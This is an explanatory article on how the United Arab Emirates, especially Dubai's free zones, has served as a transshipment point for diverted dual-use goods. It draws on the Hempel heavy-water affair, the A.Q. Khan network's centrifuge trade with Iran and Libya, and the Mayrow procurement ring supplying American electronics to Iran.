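# The United Arab Emirates as a transshipment hub for diverted dual-use goods

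## Why does so much controlled trade pass through the UAE?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the southern shore of the Persian Gulf. Its commercial capital, Dubai, is the Gulf's main entrepôt, a port where merchants buy goods from one part of the world to sell in another. For more than forty years, some of that trade has been in goods that the exporting country would have blocked had it known the real buyer. Centrifuge parts that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan's network sold to Libya went through Dubai, as did electronics for Iran and, after 2022, for Russia. The route matters more now because, since July 2026, the United States has let named companies in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without an individual license.

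Most of the items at issue are dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods, software or technology that also have military or weapons uses. Transshipment means moving goods from their country of origin to their destination through a third country, and it is legal in itself. Re-export means sending an item that originated in one country from a second country to a third, such as an American pump from Dubai to Kenya. Diversion means transferring a controlled item to a user or place not authorized to have it. According to *Export Controls* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the US government has no agreed definition of transshipment, and the Commerce Department treats it as one kind of re-export.

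### How a legal re-export works

Suppose a factory in Ohio sells a crate of pressure gauges to a trading company in Dubai, which sells it on to a brewery in Kenya. The trading company may be just a small office with a trading license. A freight forwarder, a firm that books cargo space and handles shipping papers for others, arranges the transport. The crate arrives at Jebel Ali, Dubai's main port, and goes into a warehouse in the neighboring free zone, an area with its own customs, tax and ownership rules. Goods in the free zone have not entered the local market, so the company owes no import duty on them and can store, repack or split them before sending them on.

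Several people record a destination along the way. In the table below, the consignee is the party that receives a shipment, and the end user is the party that finally uses the goods.

| Stage | Who supplies the information | Paper | Destination shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Dubai trading company | Purchase order, plus an end-user statement if the exporter needs a license | The end user and country, as the buyer describes them |
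| Departure from the US | Exporter or its forwarder | Export declaration to the US government | Country of ultimate destination, so far as the exporter knows it |
| Voyage to Dubai | Forwarder and shipping line | Bill of lading (an air waybill for air freight) | Jebel Ali, with the trading company as consignee |
| Entry to the free zone | Trading company or its agent | Declaration to Dubai Customs | The free-zone warehouse |
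| Onward shipment | Trading company and its forwarder | New invoice, exit declaration and second bill of lading | Mombasa, with the brewery as consignee |

To ship the goods onward, the trader also needs documents from the UAE Ministry of Economy and the relevant emirate's chamber of commerce, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*.

If the exporter knows the goods are going to the brewery, the American declaration has to name Kenya. But trading companies also buy for stock before they have a customer, and then the exporter can truthfully name the UAE. A declaration for the UAE is therefore unremarkable. Different people in different countries also hold the American declaration and the second bill of lading, and normally nobody compares the two.

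### Where the false declaration enters

Exporters sometimes falsely declare the UAE as the final destination of goods that are going elsewhere. The US Commerce Department alleged that an American firm, State of the Art, Inc., did this in seven export declarations between 2002 and 2004 for electronic resistors that were going to India. The case appears in the *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, which covers 1971 to 2017 and comes from the Wisconsin Project, an American research group on nuclear proliferation.

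In other cases the buyer lies about where the goods are going, and the exporter may be innocent. In 2001 a UAE company called Advance Technical Systems bought $16,000 worth of American military radar components, declared that they were for the Bangladeshi Air Force, and sent them to Pakistan. Its reported owner and a sales representative pleaded guilty in 2003 to conspiring to export military parts illegally.

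A third party can also change the papers while the goods are in transit, as happened with the heavy water described below. A diversion may not require any false papers at the American end. For example, if a Dubai company buys goods for stock in good faith and an Iranian customer asks to buy them six months later, the company breaks American law only when it ships them.

### What draws the trade to the UAE

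Dubai opened Jebel Ali port in 1979 and the free zone beside it in 1985. Companies in the zone owed no import or export duties and no personal or corporate taxes, and they were exempt from the usual rules on local ownership and minimum capital. A foreigner could therefore own a trading company outright and set it up cheaply. This suits honest small importers, but it also suits people who need front companies, which buy or receive goods in their own names to hide the real buyer. These people may need another company the next year.

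The other emirates later opened their own free zones: Fujairah in 1987, Ajman and Umm al Quwain in 1988, Sharjah in 1995, and Ras Al Khaimah in 2000. Each emirate set the terms for its zones, and Dubai ran its ports, customs and free zones through its own corporation. By 2004 the Ras Al Khaimah zone alone had more than 400 companies. A foreign investigator looking for one trader had to deal with several registries and local authorities in one country.

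The speed of transshipment also helped. The Wisconsin Project's *Dubai*, a profile from the mid-1990s, cites official records showing that a cargo could come off a ship, clear the Jebel Ali zone and be on a plane within four hours. The port has grown enormously since then, handling about 15.55 million standard container units in 2025, according to The Maritime Standard's *DP World reports record financial results for 2025*. That is more than 42,000 a day, and no customs service opens more than a small fraction of that volume.

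The UAE's non-oil trade totaled 2.94 trillion dirhams ($801.9 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Arab News' *UAE non-oil trade reaches $802bn as exports hit record* (2026). Re-exports made up 578 billion dirhams (about $157 billion) of this. That is a slower pace than in 2025, when re-exports were about 830 billion dirhams for the year, according to EnterpriseAM's *Non-oil trade hits AED 3.8 tn record*. Free zones handle a good part of the trade. The Dubai Media Office's *DIEZ records landmark Dubai non-oil trade reaching AED 491 billion in 2025* reports that the zones under DIEZ, a Dubai authority that does not cover Jebel Ali, had a 16% share of Dubai's non-oil trade that year.

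Another reason is the UAE's trade with Iran, just across the water. In the mid-1990s, when Dubai had about 600,000 people, some 70,000 of them held Iranian passports and another 70,000 were citizens of Iranian origin. Up to 70% of Dubai's imports were re-exported, almost half of them to Iran, and wooden dhows loaded with computers and home appliances left daily for Bandar Abbas and Bushehr. eNCA's *Iran's economic ties to Dubai hard to break despite war* (2026) estimates that Dubai's Iranian community now numbers several hundred thousand. According to The New Indian Express' *What's behind the UAE's decision to cut Iran trade ties?* (2026), the UAE supplied 30.6% of Iran's imports in 2024, worth roughly $21 billion, and the vast majority of UAE trade with Iran consists of re-exports, from phones to meat.

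Most trade between the UAE and Iran stopped when Iran began firing on the UAE in 2026, and some shipping resumed in late June. On August 19, after a new missile alarm, the UAE suspended all trade with Iran (Rising, *United Arab Emirates suspends trade with Iran*, 2026). The suspension runs "until further notice" (The Express Tribune, *UAE suspends all trade, financial activity with Iran 'until further notice'*, 2026). In a mid-September AFP report republished by eNCA, a Dubai wholesaler said that exports to Iran had become impossible, though Iranian goods were still arriving, some through Omani ports. Merchants in Dubai expected the trade to come back.

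### What American law reaches

Until recently most of this commerce broke no law in Dubai. A US official in the mid-1990s thought "ninety-nine percent of the trade is legal from Dubai's standpoint", and the UAE passed its own law on strategic exports only in 2007. The rules traders broke were usually foreign, above all American, because American law still applies to many goods after they leave the United States.

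The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers U.S. controls on dual-use exports. It keeps a list of controlled items, and exporters must determine whether a shipment needs a license, or advance government permission, based on the item, country, user and use. A license exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without an individual license if set conditions are met. These rules also cover re-exports, so a Dubai trader sending an American item to a third country may need U.S. authorization, even if the trader operates only in Dubai.

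BIS also publishes the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports require a license, which BIS often refuses. It conducts end-use checks too, in which officials visit a buyer before BIS grants a license, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or after shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS has posted an export control officer to the US consulate in Dubai to do this work.

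Many goods need no license to go to the UAE. Items under BIS authority that are not on the control list are classed as EAR99, which covers most ordinary commercial products, and exporters can generally send these to most countries without a license. Many dual-use items on the list also need no license for most destinations. But the requirement depends on where the item is going and who will use it. An unlisted part that may go freely to a Dubai wholesaler generally needs a license to go to Iran, which is under an American embargo, or to a company on the Entity List.

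A smuggler can avoid a license application by declaring the UAE as the destination of a part that needs no license to go there. No official then asks who the buyer is before the part ships. Even cheap parts can be used in weapons, such as the commonly available electronic switches that GAO says ended up in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The government looks at an individual sale of such goods only if BIS picks it for a check after shipment.

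### An early case: Alfred Hempel's heavy water

Heavy water is made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It has laboratory uses, but it matters mainly because it lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such a reactor produces plutonium. In *Testimony* (1988), the law professor Gary Milhollin told a West German parliamentary committee that about twenty tons of heavy water can keep a reactor making enough plutonium for one bomb a year. States that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty could export it to a country not recognized as a nuclear-weapon state only under international inspection. India wanted heavy water without inspections, and its new reactor at Madras was standing idle for lack of it.

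In 1982 Alfred Hempel, a West German broker, routed seventy tons of heavy water from China through Dubai, with sixty tons going on to India and ten to Argentina, according to the Wisconsin Project's chronology. The split is uncertain, because *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* (Milhollin, 1988) cites a *Der Spiegel* report that gave about fifty tons to Argentina and twenty to India for July to November of that year. The chronology's figures may be a correction, since Milhollin directed the Wisconsin Project and the chronology is much later than his paper. Both accounts give the same total and the same two buyers.

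Dubai's part in the scheme was to separate the seller from the buyer. In Milhollin's view, China would probably not have sold to India directly, so the water had to go first to an intermediate point that Hempel chose. The seller and the buyer could then each say they did not know who the other was.

The next year, Hempel's company gave a Norwegian manufacturer of heavy water an end-user statement promising peaceful research and no re-export to countries outside the treaty, along with a German government certificate saying the water would enter Germany. Based on these documents, Norway licensed the export of about fifteen tons to Frankfurt. While the loaded plane was on the tarmac in Oslo, the pilot filed a new flight plan for Basel. There the plane took on Soviet heavy water, then flew to Bombay with a brief stop in Dubai. In 1985 another 6.8 tons of Soviet heavy water reached a bonded warehouse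 in Zurich, where someone changed the destination on the papers from Europe to Sharjah, the emirate next to Dubai, and that shipment also went to India.

Every government involved had a document in proper form. West Germany declined to investigate the Norwegian shipment, saying that the heavy water had never touched German soil. India denies that it ever imported heavy water secretly, but the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* describes shipping declarations, company audits and diplomatic cables that record the sales, including flight numbers and, in one case, the bribes. The UAE served as a landing point and as an address for the paperwork, and none of these accounts implicates an Emirati official.

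### What the known cases can and cannot show

The Hempel affair is unusual because it came to light through journalists, a law professor and leaked documents. Most of what the public knows about diversion through the UAE comes from American prosecutions, Commerce Department penalties and sanctions notices, and many entries in the Wisconsin Project's chronology cite one of these sources. Some of those entries rest on guilty pleas, but others rest on indictments, which are only accusations, or on Commerce Department settlements, which may involve no finding by a court.

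Such a list overrepresents American goods and the destinations that American investigators care about, especially Iran. A Chinese or German component that took the same route would seldom appear on it. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for evidence of weapons programs after the invasion, examined the trade from the buyer's side. In 2004 it named twenty UAE firms that it suspected of acting as intermediaries or front companies for Saddam Hussein's government.

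Nobody can calculate a rate of diversion from the cases either. The official figures for trade with Iran leave out smuggling, and the value of a seized shipment is a poor guide to its importance. Radar parts worth $16,000, for example, are a tiny share of a re-export trade worth well over $150 billion. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because more cases in a decade may mean that traders diverted more goods or that the United States sent more agents to look for them.

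## How did the A.Q. Khan nuclear network use Dubai?

Khan's network dealt mainly in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a rotor at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them in cascades. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, while highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs.

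Khan learned the technology in the Netherlands, where he worked from 1972 for a subcontractor of the European enrichment consortium Urenco. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact information for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). Pakistan's industry could not make most of the parts, so he needed the suppliers as much as the blueprints.

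### Buying for Pakistan

Centrifuge motors need inverters, electrical units that supply a steady current at the right frequency. Spinning mills use them too. Pakistan bought some in Britain until the government banned their export in November 1978, and then tried Canada. Members of Parliament were still asking about the ban the next summer (Hansard, 1979).

In July 1980 two officials of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission arrived in Montreal with a list of inverter parts, according to Canadian court papers described by the Indian newspaper DNA. Two small electrical shops bought the parts from the manufacturers, and the parts were then repackaged and shipped through the Middle East to Pakistan. Canadian prosecutors charged three men. The court fined two of them $3,000 each on a minor charge and acquitted the third, because hearsay rules kept prosecutors from explaining what jobs the two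 Pakistani visitors held.

In *Musharraf's Mess* (2004), the British journalist Simon Henderson recalls reporting in the *Financial Times* in December 1980 that inverters bought in Canada had gone to Khalid Jassim General Trading, a company in Dubai. Its director was then a business partner of Peter Griffin, a British trader who sold equipment to Pakistan. At the company's office, Henderson noticed a large package of infrared thermometers from a New Jersey manufacturer, supposedly for a cement factory in Sharjah. These thermometers measure temperature without contact, and Henderson's inquiries suggested that they would suit a spinning centrifuge. They would also suit a cement kiln, so the package alone did not prove that they were meant for centrifuges.

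Through Dubai, the Canadian sellers could deal with a commercial customer who was not Pakistani. Pakistan used Kuwait and Sharjah in the same way, according to Henderson, who thought it may also have wanted to hide its purchases from Israeli intelligence. In 1979, Griffin told Henderson that he had sold £800,000 worth of goods to the organization building Pakistan's enrichment plant, and that none of the sales broke the rules. Henderson knew of no illegal export by Griffin, though he suspected that some of his exports came close to breaking the law.

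### Selling to Iran

By the mid-1980s Khan was reportedly ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. He began selling through many of the same channels he had used to buy.

In January 2005, Iran showed inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a handwritten page that it described as a foreign intermediary's offer from 1987. According to an IAEA statement reproduced in *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (Lewis, 2005), the page listed a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. It also listed equipment for turning enriched uranium back into metal and casting it, a step toward a bomb core. Iran says it took only the drawings and some components of two disassembled centrifuges.

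*The Washington Post* reported that the meeting took place in Dubai, with three Iranian officials, the German engineer Heinz Mebus and the Sri Lankan businessman Mohamed Farouq present. A summary by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2005) described the venue as "a dusty Dubai office". Inter Press Service, however, reported that Iranian scientists received the page at their first meeting with the network, in Zurich in July 1987. Meetings may have taken place in both cities, since Iran later gave the IAEA a chronology of several contacts in 1986 and 1987. The inspectors never established who wrote the page, and the evidence for the Dubai meeting comes from the *Post*.

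In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary told Iraqi intelligence that Khan would help Iraq enrich uranium and build a bomb, and would obtain materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. UN inspectors found an Iraqi memo describing the offer in 1995. The Iraqis suspected a trap and apparently received nothing, and the inspectors never determined whether the offer was genuine.

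The network also stored equipment in Dubai. Libya agreed around 1991 to buy technology for the P-1, Pakistan's early centrifuge with an aluminum rotor, but a UN embargo interrupted the deal the following year. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya. In 1993 the network had a new buyer in Iran. The IAEA concluded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), a report on Iran, that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods Iran received from 1994 to 1996. Iranian scientists told the agency that they had seen and received some of the equipment stored in Dubai.

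Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, who handled the shipping, gave a different account. Usually called B.S.A. Tahir, he was a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and a nephew of Farouq, according to Rediff, an Indian news site. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) summarizes what he told investigators. He said that in 1994 or 1995, Khan asked him to send Iran two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan. Tahir had them transshipped in Dubai onto a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. An Iranian brought the payment, about $3 million in UAE dirhams, in two briefcases, and Khan's associates kept the cash in an apartment where Khan stayed on his visits.

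The goods may have come from equipment Pakistan had discarded, from Libya's undelivered order, or from both. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), put the early exports to Iran at 500 P-1 centrifuges, some retired from Pakistan's program and others made under contract for the network. The IAEA's account of where the stock came from is better supported than Tahir's, because the agency compared interviews in Libya with those of network members and with shipping documents, while Tahir's account relies on one man's memory of a deal ten years earlier. Laufer says that the $3 million bought parts for the more advanced P-2 centrifuge, but the IAEA found no credible evidence that Iran acquired any P-2 parts in those years.

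Iran complained about the quality of the P-1 parts, and at a meeting in Dubai in 1996 the network compensated it with a full set of general P-2 drawings. Key members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA, so the evidence for the 1996 meeting is much stronger than for the one in 1987.

Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* (2005) reports, citing the Pakistani government, that Khan traveled to Dubai 41 times from 1999 on, and that he kept a penthouse there. A former colleague told the magazine that Khan would set up dozens of shell companies for a shipment, each no more than "a fax machine and an empty office," and close them once the deal was done. Pakistani sources said that he laundered his profits through gold dealers. The colleague and the sources are unnamed, but their claims fit the cash payment that Tahir described, and paying with a briefcase of dirhams leaves no bank transfer for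 foreign investigators to trace.

### What Libya ordered

Libya returned to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P-2 centrifuges, which can spin faster because their rotors are made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000. The order also covered the rest of a plant: stations to feed the gas in and draw off the enriched and depleted streams, vacuum equipment, piping and drive systems.

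Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) puts the capacity of a plant with 10,000 P-2 centrifuges at roughly 50,000 units a year. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 units, so Libya could have made some 250 kilograms a year, enough for more than ten bombs. Most accounts put the price at $100 million, but *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, repeats former CIA director George Tenet's story that the Libyans said they had thought it was $200 million.

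Each P-2 has about 100 different components, which meant around a million parts. Khan's associates decided to have them made outside Pakistan. The IAEA lists 13 countries, including the UAE, whose companies or other entities were involved in making and shipping the goods.

One of the contracts began in late 1999 at a dinner in a wealthy Arab's home in Dubai, where Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who had settled in South Africa, whether his firm could make "certain pipe work systems" for an unnamed client. Wisser gave this account to the police, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004). Tahir said the pipes were for a refinery in the UAE. Wisser found this hard to believe but asked no more, and he took a $1 million commission for bringing in Johan Meyer, the owner of a South African engineering company called Tradefin. Tahir refused to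 meet Meyer. He had Wisser relay requests for payment by telephone, and the money came from Dubai.

Meyer later admitted that he knew he was building part of a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he did not know which country it was for. The Dubai end of the business had concealed the customer's identity from him.

The table shows what happened to the main parts of the order, according to the Malaysian police, the Los Angeles Times, and Albright and Hinderstein.

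| What Libya needed | Source | Use of Dubai | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary aluminum parts | SCOPE, a factory in Malaysia | Declared destination, then reshipment | Four shipments left Malaysia; Italy and the US seized parts in October 2003 |
| Pipes, pumps and valves for the gas | Tradefin, South Africa | Deal made there, payments sent from there | South African police found the system in 11 containers in September 2004 |
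| Machine tools and furnaces for a workshop to make further parts | Mostly from or through Spain and Italy | Transit | Libya had an extensive collection by late 2003 |
| Lathe for making rotors | Gulf Technical Industries, Dubai | Sent to South Africa in 2000 and returned in 2001 | American investigators found it in Libya |
| Electrical cabinets and voltage regulators | A supplier in Turkey | Transit | Reached Libya after the seizure, by Tahir's account |
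| Maraging steel rotors | Tradefin tried to make them | None known | Never delivered |

### From the Malaysian factory to the ship

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) was a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with about 30 permanent staff. It belonged to a Malaysian group that served the petroleum industry. Tahir offered SCOPE an order for precision parts, which its staff understood were for oil and gas companies in Dubai. He also supplied a Swiss technical consultant, Urs Tinner, who set up the machines.

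The Malaysian police put the order at 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the exchange rate of the time. Laufer gives $13 million for 25,000 parts, probably writing dollars by mistake instead of ringgit. The figure of 25,000 is also doubtful, because the parts Italy took off the ship total 25,442 on the police list, and there had been earlier shipments.

SCOPE made four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. The Malaysian police did not say who owned Aryash or whether it had any other business. They also found a delivery note from August 2002, addressed to Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai, for a consignment that Tinner had redirected to Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, also in Dubai. SCOPE's records correctly showed that it had sent its goods to Dubai, but no document at the company mentioned Libya.

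Peter Griffin founded the trading firm Gulf Technical Industries in 2000, and his son Paul later ran it. The Taipei Times reported in February 2004 that, according to Scomi executives, Tahir had claimed to represent the firm. American and British investigators said the firm put the centrifuge parts on the ship for Libya, while the Malaysian police said Tahir sent them. Both accounts would be true if Tahir shipped the parts in the firm's name. The Griffins denied any dealings with Libya or in nuclear equipment, and nobody had charged them by late 2004.

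SMB Computer was Tahir's own company, at least at the start. President George W. Bush called it a front for the network in a speech in February 2004. Dubai government records showed that Tahir had founded it in 1981 with 49% of the shares, and that a UAE citizen held the other 51%, as the law required. After the speech, Tahir's brother said that Tahir neither owned a share in the wider SMB Group nor helped run it, but the Malaysian police described Tahir as its managing director and co-owner with his brother. Unlike the empty offices that Khan's former colleague described, SMB had salesmen, technicians and a headquarters full of ringing telephones, so a visiting official would have found a real computer business.

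The network also used Dubai to change how goods were described. According to Albright and Hinderstein, workshops routinely sent finished parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the parts were repackaged there for Libya. Time reports that SCOPE's parts went to Libya through SMB as "used machinery." The cargo on the ship only partly fits this account, because the pieces were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. Whether or not anyone had repackaged them, new shipping papers were apparently enough without hiding the maker.

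### Why the parts looked harmless

The seized containers held casings, flanges, spacers, rings and similar aluminum parts. The Malaysian police showed photographs of them to the country's nuclear licensing board, which said the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components." Its experts said they would have needed to know about the network first. The police were using this opinion to clear a Malaysian company, and the experts would have learned more from handling the parts than from photographs. Still, a customs officer in Dubai who opened a box would have known less than the experts did. Asking Aryash Trading why it wanted 2,208 identical casings might have been more productive than inspecting one.

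The production process also kept the makers ignorant. Tinner collected his drawings as soon as a component was finished and erased the files from the factory's computers, telling the staff he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

Some parts crossed several borders before they were complete. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), from ISIS, the Washington research institute that Albright heads, traces the production of one motor housing. The aluminum came through a metal dealer in Singapore, a Swiss firm machined the housing, and a workshop in Turkey put the motor in. The work looked like ordinary engineering to each company, and each government saw at most one stage of it.

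The Malaysian police said that the aluminum SCOPE bought was not a controlled material, but invoices that ISIS obtained partly contradict this. One from June 2002 includes tubes of a high-strength alloy for P-1 rotors. Such tubes are on international lists of nuclear-related dual-use goods and usually need a license. An exporter or licensing official therefore had reason to question the order at at least one point in the supply chain outside the UAE.

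Checks also failed outside Dubai. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. Albright and Hinderstein point out that companies there could buy from other member states with essentially no check on the end use, because those states assumed that a fellow member was policing its own firms. Dubai still handled most of the traffic, and most of the items that inspectors found in Libya had passed through it, some more than once.

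Rotors were harder to disguise and to make. Tradefin gave up trying to make them because it could not get the special steel in South Africa. Libya never received any rotors for its P-2 order, so it could not assemble one working machine from the hundreds of thousands of other parts it had ordered.

### How foreign intelligence found the network

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan in the early 1970s, and American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the surveillance could continue. For years afterward, Western agencies knew he was buying for Pakistan but apparently missed that he had begun to sell. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, according to Albright and Hinderstein, and had informants inside it by 2003, according to RUSI.

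Tinner was one of the sources. Some reports say he began working for the CIA in 2000 or 2001, but Swiss prosecutors dated the formal relationship to 2003 and thought he may have been a reluctant source before then. He has said that he falsified some components. ISIS doubts that he was doing so in early 2002, when he was complaining to the metal dealer about the quality of its aluminum.

The date the informant in the factory began working for the CIA matters because three shipments from SCOPE got through before the agencies stopped one. If he was informing from the beginning, the CIA may have let those three pass to protect him or to learn who else was involved. If he began only in 2003, the CIA may not have known about the early shipments. The published evidence does not establish when he began.

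The last shipment left Dubai on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Tripoli. An American satellite was tracking the ship on October 4, 2003, as it left the Suez Canal and entered the Mediterranean. It diverted to Taranto in southern Italy in an operation involving American, British and German authorities. By one account that RUSI cites, officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took five of them to a guarded warehouse. If that account is right, the officials already knew, or thought they knew, what was on board.

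Those who seized cargo from the *BBC China* missed centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also on board, and these went on to Libya. In March 2004, three months after Libya had publicly given up its weapons program, another container of P-2 parts arrived on the same ship, and the Libyans reported it themselves. Tahir also told the Malaysian police that he had arranged to ship Turkish electrical cabinets and voltage regulators through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that they reached Libya without trouble. The claim about the Dubai shipment rests on his word, and the police readily repeated it because they were annoyed that the world was blaming Malaysia. Albright and Hinderstein also report the missed Turkish parts on the ship.

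The agencies kept the seizure secret for weeks. On November 10, officers of the CIA and Britain's MI6 told the Malaysian police what they knew, and on December 19 Libya announced it was giving up its program. The seizure was one of several reasons for its decision.

Libya's disclosures then exposed suppliers that the informants had not named. Tahir had not told the Malaysian police about the South African factory. American investigators found the lathe in Libya, along with import and export records that led back to Tradefin. When South African police first looked, they found only that the company had imported one lathe from Gulf Technical Industries and later returned it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 30, 2004) mentions a consignment of gas-handling equipment meant for Libya that had never arrived. Two days later, the police raided Tradefin and found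 200 tons of it packed for shipment.

In these accounts, customs officers in Dubai, Malaysia, Turkey and Spain found nothing. Informants, satellites and finally the customer's confession brought the network down. Even with sources inside the network and the ship in port, the agencies caught only part of the cargo.

### What happened to the people in Dubai

Malaysia, where Tahir had permanent residence through his wife, dealt with him before the UAE did. The day after Malaysia published its report, its police chief said that Tahir had broken no Malaysian law and was free to leave, according to Fox News' *Confessed Nuclear Black Marketeer Freed*. The government later detained him without making any charges public, and as of early 2005 it had not let the IAEA question him. The Los Angeles Times dates his detention to November 2003, which is hard to reconcile with the police chief's statement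 three months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, was pardoned and was placed under house arrest. Pakistan never let foreign investigators interview him.

Little is publicly known about the UAE's response. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2005 that investigators in Britain and the UAE were looking into Peter and Paul Griffin, and that inquiries in the UAE and other countries had revealed a good deal about the network. Their list of ten countries where prosecutions were under way does not include the UAE. They do not accuse the Emirati government of knowing what Tahir was shipping, and neither do the Malaysian police or the IAEA.

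The UAE had no law on strategic exports until 2007, so sending aluminum casings from Dubai to Libya in 2003 was probably not a crime in the UAE unless Emirati prosecutors could prove that the papers were false.

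## How have American components reached Iran through Dubai?

Khan's network sold Iran drawings and parts for centrifuges. Other traders in Dubai have supplied Iran with ordinary American components, which they bought from manufacturers and distributors with thousands of other customers. Since 1995 the United States has banned nearly all exports to Iran without a license from the Treasury Department, which refuses most applications for anything except food and medical goods. According to GAO's *Iran Sanctions* (2010), the ban also covers sales to other countries if the exporter has reason to know that the goods are meant for Iran. An Iranian factory that wants American microchips, even cheap ones, therefore needs a buyer in another country who will not tell the seller where they are going.

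### An order placed through Mayrow

Mayrow General Trading and its sister firms, Majidco Micro Electronics, Micatic General Trading and Atlinx Electronics, shared a flat and two shops in Deira, an old commercial district of Dubai. Iran Watch's *Mayrow General Trading*, a profile on a Wisconsin Project website, names Ali Akbar Yahya as Mayrow's general manager and F.N. Yaghmaei as another manager. Both men were Iranian, and Yahya was also a British citizen.

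In September 2008 a federal grand jury in Miami indicted the two men, the four firms and ten other defendants. Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009) use the indictment to describe each order in *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks*. No defendant had stood trial when they wrote, so the details of the orders below are allegations.

Around January 21, 2004, an unnamed broker arranged for Atlinx, a Dubai wholesaler, to buy 120 field-programmable gate arrays from a company in Mountain View, California. These chips, whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase, go into both civilian and military equipment. The broker used an end-user statement saying that the chips would go to Heliopolis, Egypt, which made the deal look like a routine purchase for an Egyptian customer. The chips went to Atlinx in Dubai in February, and a company in Iran received them around March 9.

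The table shows some of the other orders. Neda Industrial Group is a company in Tehran. A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, like those that run household appliances. A field communicator is a handheld device for setting up industrial instruments.

| Date of order | Buyer | Goods and location of the American supplier | End user named to the supplier | Alleged delivery in Iran |
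|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Majidco, through the supplier's Amsterdam office | 7,500 microcontrollers, Arizona | Not stated | Neda, around May 31 |
| March 2004 | Majidco | 2,000 microprocessors and 2,000 line drivers, California | Majidco | Neda, around April 1 |
| June 2004 | Majidco | 1,778 microcontrollers, Minnesota | Al-Arjas Company, Dubai | Neda, around July 19 (1,717 arrived) |
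| July 2005 | Mayrow and Micatic | GPS units and other items, Florida | Mayrow | Unnamed company, January 2006 |
| May 2006 | Mayrow, through Telectron in Abu Dhabi | Field communicators, Massachusetts | Not stated | Unnamed company, around May 27 |

The March 2004 order reached Tehran about two weeks after Majidco placed it. Majidco had named itself as the end user of the 2,000 microprocessors, although a trading company normally resells what it buys. The supplier could have asked who Majidco's customer was, but nothing obliged Majidco to answer truthfully.

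Albright and colleagues think the managers split the orders among four companies to make each one less conspicuous. All four had the same address, and Mayrow sometimes paid for goods that one of the others had ordered. A supplier who dealt with two of them might have noticed the connection, but one who dealt only with Atlinx had no reason to look up Mayrow. Some orders went through the Amsterdam and Dublin offices of an American manufacturer, which put a European sale between the factory and Dubai. All sixteen defendants were foreign. The US attorney in Miami invited American suppliers to come forward if they had unwittingly helped the defendants.

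### What the parts were for

American officials connected these purchases to the roadside bombs insurgents used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Federal Register's *General Order Concerning Mayrow General Trading and Related Entities* (2006) states that the firms had acquired electronics "capable of being used to construct Improvised Explosive Devices" and that bombs used against American and allied forces had contained these commodities. Albright and colleagues make the weaker claim that the bombs had contained the same types of items, a description that would also fit a microcontroller from any other distributor.

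The U.S. Department of Justice press release *Sixteen Foreign Nationals and Corporations Indicted on Charges of Illegally Exporting Potential* (2008) gives totals for the whole network, including 12,000 microcontrollers, more than 5,000 integrated circuits, about 345 GPS units and 120 gate arrays. It describes all of these as having potential military uses, including in bombs.

Bomb-making does not explain all of the network's goods. The indictment also mentions a high-powered microwave amplifier, and the field communicators would more typically be used in a refinery or chemical plant. The network probably served several customers with different needs. Many of the parts were cheap and common, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Break up of Iranian IED procurement ring* (2008) reports that some of the diverted goods were controlled for missile-technology or national security reasons,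 and that others were on the separate American list of military items.

### How Washington responded

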